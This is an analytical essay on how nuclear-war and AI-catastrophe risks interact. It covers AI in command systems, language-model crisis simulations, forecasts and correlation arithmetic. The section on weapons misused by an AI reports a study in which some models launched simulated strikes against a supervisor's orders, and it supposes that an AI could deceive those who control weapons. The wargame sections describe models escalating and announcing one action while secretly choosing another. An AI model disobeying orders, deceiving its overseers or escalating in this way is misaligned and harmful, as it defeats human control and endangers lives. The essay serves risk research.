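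0.5 × 0.06 × 0.032 + 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.0107 = 0.107%

which is only a quarter more than the 0.085% for independent risks. A rarer and more violent cause has a larger effect. If a great-power war has a 10% probability and makes each risk ten times as high as it would be without the war, the chance of both is about 0.26%, or three times the independent figure.

Some shared causes raise one risk and lower the other. A war over Taiwan would make nuclear use more likely, but it could shut down the factories that make most of the world's advanced chips, which would slow AI development.

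### AI in warning and command systems

Governments keep the details of their nuclear command systems secret, so most of the public evidence on this path consists of official statements and experts' arguments. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that many experts, including former military officials, warn that false or corrupted data could "poison" AI-assisted systems and lead to a misguided launch. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, says AI could instead process warning data more accurately, reduce false alarms and prevent accidental launches.

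Barrett and colleagues' 2013 false-alarm model can represent both effects. In the model, American leaders who fear a submarine attack during a crisis have a 40% chance of reaching their deadline for a decision before officers have explained the alarm. If AI halved the time officers need to explain an alarm, the chance would fall to 16%. If faster weapons or faster opponents halved the time for a decision, the chance would rise to 63%. If both times halved, the two effects would cancel and the chance would stay at 40%.

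AI could also weaken the protection that two kinds of sensor give against false alarms. Suppose that satellites and radar each have a 1% chance of mistaking some harmless event for an attack. The chance that both are wrong is one in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but it could be as high as one in 100 if the same faulty AI software interprets both signals.

The 2024 nuclear survey gives a rough idea of the risk from this path. Specialists expected limits on AI in the command systems of five nuclear powers to cut the risk of catastrophe by 20%, while superforecasters expected a 7% cut, counting only the policy's own effect. The specialists' figure implies that they attribute at least a fifth of their 5% forecast, or about 0.05% a year, to AI in command systems. The share could be larger because an agreement among five states would not remove every dangerous use.

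Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*). Nuclear-armed states have been less willing to accept a demand from others. Six of them voted against a draft resolution calling for human control of nuclear command systems, which a UN committee approved by 118 votes to 9, the United Nations reported. The General Assembly adopted the resolution in December 2025 without the support of any nuclear-armed state (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*). A year later, all nine boycotted a conference at which 75 countries repeated the demand (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*).

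These votes do not show that any government plans to let a machine launch weapons, but a government might see an advantage in doing so. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when an automated system backs them, because people have less control. A promise of human control also covers only the final decision. Jensen and colleagues point out that AI may still shape the assessments and options given to the person who decides.

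### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles provide this ability because they are hard to find. AI could make them easier to find by combining satellite images, sonar recordings and other data. A government that expected to lose its hidden weapons might fire them early in a crisis, or give local commanders more freedom to launch them.

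This argument had little effect on the 2024 forecasters. Williams and colleagues report that the median participant would not change their forecast of a nuclear catastrophe if they learned that missile submarines had become easier to detect. But participants expected somewhat more danger if states mixed their nuclear and conventional forces more closely, since an attack on one could then hit the other.

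One possible reason for their calm is that finding most of the submarines is not enough. If an attacker had an independent 90% chance of finding and destroying each of ten submarines, the probability of destroying all ten would be only 35%. A single survivor could still devastate many cities. At 99% for each, the probability would rise to 90%, so a large improvement in detection could matter. Mobile missiles may become vulnerable sooner, because they travel on land where satellites can see them. If they do, a state with few submarines would have more reason to fear a surprise attack than the United States or Russia.

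### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have studied AI advice more directly by putting language models in charge of imaginary countries. In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, five models responded to one another over 14 simulated days by choosing from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. According to the summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five models escalated at first and were prone to arms races, and their escalations followed no predictable pattern. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and nuclear attacks were rare.

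In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), 214 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, and language models simulated the same teams. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and they reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The game had no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether models are more likely than people to use nuclear weapons.

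Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, had three models play a much longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 crises, for a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only the side that had made the move.

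At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Opponents backed down after only about a quarter of nuclear moves. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but in two of these GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower step and a simulated accident escalated it to all-out war.

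Time pressure seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A tester who ran only the games without a deadline would have thought the model cautious. Payne acknowledges that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios could explain part of the change.

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, found far less nuclear use. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which real country was making the decision. This produced 9,514 prompts, and eight models answered each one five times. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22%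 depending on the model.

Part of the difference between the two studies comes from what they count. Jensen and colleagues count single answers, whereas Payne counts whole games, each with about 31 decisions on average. If every decision had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ = 47%

Reaching 95% would take a rate of about 9% per decision. The rest of the difference probably comes from how the studies were designed. Payne's models had an opponent to beat, a record of past betrayals and sometimes a deadline, while those in the other study gave only one recommendation. Real crises involve repeated decisions, so a low rate per answer is less reassuring than it looks.

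The models' advice was also unreliable. Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers agreed for just 43% of prompts. For 24% of prompts, a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though this may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

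To turn these rates into a probability of nuclear war, an analyst would need to know how often leaders consult such models in a crisis and how often they would follow a recommendation that their human advisers opposed. Payne stresses that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and that his states and victory conditions are artificial. Still, the experiments show that a model can seem restrained in one test and reckless in another, which makes it hard to certify any model as a safe adviser. Jensen and colleagues also warn that tools that suggest nuclear threats so readily could make such threats seem normal.

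### Attacking a rival's AI programme

A government might also start a war because it feared what a rival's AI would do. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), argue that a state close to building superintelligent AI would threaten every other state, because it might use the system to dominate them or lose control of it. They expect rivals to respond with sabotage, escalating from espionage and cyberattacks to, at the extreme, physical strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, and hope the threat of sabotage would discourage states from racing to build superintelligence.

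The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in an important respect, as Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everybody can see, but sabotage would have to come before the dangerous system existed. A government that misjudged a rival's progress could strike too late, or attack a project that posed no threat. Software is also easier to copy and move than a missile silo, so destroying one data centre might only delay the project. A rival with nuclear weapons might treat a strike on its territory as the start of a larger war.

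One Samotsvety forecaster estimated the chance that a war would kill more than a million people in a single year at some point in the next ten years. The forecaster gave 60% if superintelligence arrived in that time, mainly because it would destabilise relations between states, and 25% if it did not. Both figures are rough guesses, and they include non-nuclear wars.

A preventive strike on an AI programme could lead to nuclear war, but if it destroyed the programme, it would also make an AI catastrophe less likely. This path therefore links AI development to nuclear war while making it less likely that both catastrophes occur.

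### Weapons misused by an AI system

An AI system pursuing its own aims could use nuclear weapons by gaining control of them or by deceiving the people who control them. Participants in the 2022 tournament disagreed about whether armed forces would ever give a system the opportunity to do so. The experimental evidence comes only from simulations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models in which some launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not prevent such behaviour.

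Disobedience in a role-play is a reason to worry about the model, but it is weak evidence about the chance of a real launch. The simulated weapons had no locks, crews or separate chain of command, and a model may behave differently when it classifies a situation as fictional. If an AI did disobey orders and launch real weapons, and a tenth of humanity died, the event would count as both a nuclear catastrophe and an AI catastrophe, which makes this the most direct way for the two risks to overlap completely.

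### How a nuclear war would delay AI

A large nuclear war would probably interrupt AI development. Training advanced models requires chip factories, data centres, reliable electricity and many specialists, most of them in countries likely to be targeted. Survivors short of food would have few resources left to rebuild or maintain these.

The superforecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100, which implies a 1.4% risk between 2050 and 2100 if none occurs before then. If a nuclear war in 2050 stopped AI for 20 years and the yearly risk then returned to its earlier level, the risk over those 50 years would fall to roughly 0.85%. The delay would postpone much of the danger beyond 2100 rather than remove it, and could even leave the later risk higher if the war destroyed the institutions that might have made AI safe.

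A nuclear war makes a later AI catastrophe less likely for a time, but an AI catastrophe could make a later nuclear war more likely, for example if governments blamed one another for the damage. A single correlation for the whole century would ignore the order of events and average these opposite effects.

### The chance of both and the chance of either

The superforecasters' medians of 4% and 2.13% show how much dependence can matter. If the catastrophes are independent, the chance of both by 2100 is

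0.04 × 0.0213 = 0.085%

The chance of both catastrophes is highest, at 2.13%, if every AI catastrophe is also a nuclear one. That is 25 times the chance if the two are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is the sum of the two probabilities minus the chance of both. It is about 6.04% if the two are independent, 4% if they overlap fully, and at most 6.13%, if they never happen together.

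The correlation coefficient measures dependence on a scale that runs from −1 to 1, with zero for independent events. If n is the probability of the nuclear catastrophe, a that of the AI catastrophe and b that of both, the coefficient is

(b − na) / √(n(1 − n) × a(1 − a))

With b at its maximum of 0.0213, the coefficient is (0.0213 − 0.00085) / 0.0283, or about 0.72. It cannot reach 1 because the nuclear catastrophe is more likely than the AI one, so some nuclear catastrophes must happen without an AI catastrophe. With b at zero, the coefficient is at its minimum of −0.03. This is close to zero because two rare events seldom coincide by chance, so ruling out the coincidence barely changes the coefficient.

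| If a nuclear catastrophe happens, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is | Chance of both | Chance of at least one | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 6.13% | −0.03 |
| Half its usual level (1.07%) | 0.04% | 6.09% | −0.02 |
| Unchanged (2.13%) | 0.085% | 6.04% | 0 |
| Three times as high (6.4%) | 0.26% | 5.87% | 0.06 |
| Ten times as high (21%) | 0.85% | 5.28% | 0.27 |
| As high as it can be (53%) | 2.13% | 4% | 0.72 |

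The two risks can be strongly dependent even when the correlation between them looks negligible. A correlation of 0.06, which a social scientist might dismiss, means that a nuclear catastrophe triples the chance of an AI catastrophe.

Someone who wants to know the chance of at least one catastrophe can almost ignore dependence. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022, the range from 4% to 6.13% is about 0.05% to 0.08% a year, which is much narrower than the disagreement among forecasters about either risk. Dependence matters more to someone planning food stores or shelters for a world that suffers both catastrophes, because the chance of both spans a 25-fold range, which extends to zero if a nuclear war would rule out an AI catastrophe.

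### The missing forecasts

Researchers need the number in the table's first column, but no published survey appears to have collected it. The closest results cover different questions. The 2024 nuclear specialists judged how wars and weapons tests would change the nuclear risk, and how much limiting AI in command systems would reduce it. Samotsvety's forecaster linked superintelligence to war of any kind. The 2026 AI panel gave probabilities for an AI catastrophe and for a catastrophe from any cause, but not for a nuclear catastrophe given that an AI catastrophe had already happened.

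A survey could fill the gap by asking how likely an AI catastrophe would be by 2100 if a nuclear catastrophe came first, and how likely a nuclear catastrophe would be if an AI catastrophe came first. It would also need to ask about the chance of a single event that counts as both, because neither catastrophe comes first in that case. The answers might be incoherent, judging by the contradictions that Williams and colleagues had to discard, but respondents would at least have to decide whether they expect one disaster to prevent the other or cause it.

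Assuming rapid AI progress, the Forecasting Research Institute's AI panel gave median estimates of 10% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 15% for a catastrophe from any cause. The difference of 5 percentage points is the chance that another cause leads to a catastrophe and AI does not. The total chance of a catastrophe from other causes depends on how much they overlap with AI. It is 5.6% (1 − 0.85/0.90) if they are independent of AI, and 15% if every AI catastrophe would also count as a war, a pandemic or some other disaster. The panellists disagreed about how far AI is entangled with the other causes.

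### Events that count under both headings

Overlapping definitions affect totals even when everyone agrees about what will happen. Suppose that wars started by AI account for one percentage point of the superforecasters' 4% for nuclear weapons, and that no other catastrophes coincide. If their 2.13% for AI includes the same wars, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5.1%. Adding the two figures would count those wars twice, as it would with Samotsvety's figures for war and AI. If the 2.13% excludes those wars because nuclear weapons did the killing, the total is about 6.1%.

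The choice of definition can also reverse the ranking. If the AI figure leaves out wars that AI starts, and an analyst moves that one percentage point from nuclear weapons to AI, the nuclear figure falls from 4% to 3% and the AI figure rises from 2.13% to 3.13%. AI then ranks first, although no one's estimate of any event has changed. The order flips once AI causes slightly less than a quarter of nuclear catastrophes. The 2024 specialists estimated that limits on AI in command systems would remove a fifth of the nuclear risk, which is close to that point, while the superforecasters estimated 7%, well below it.
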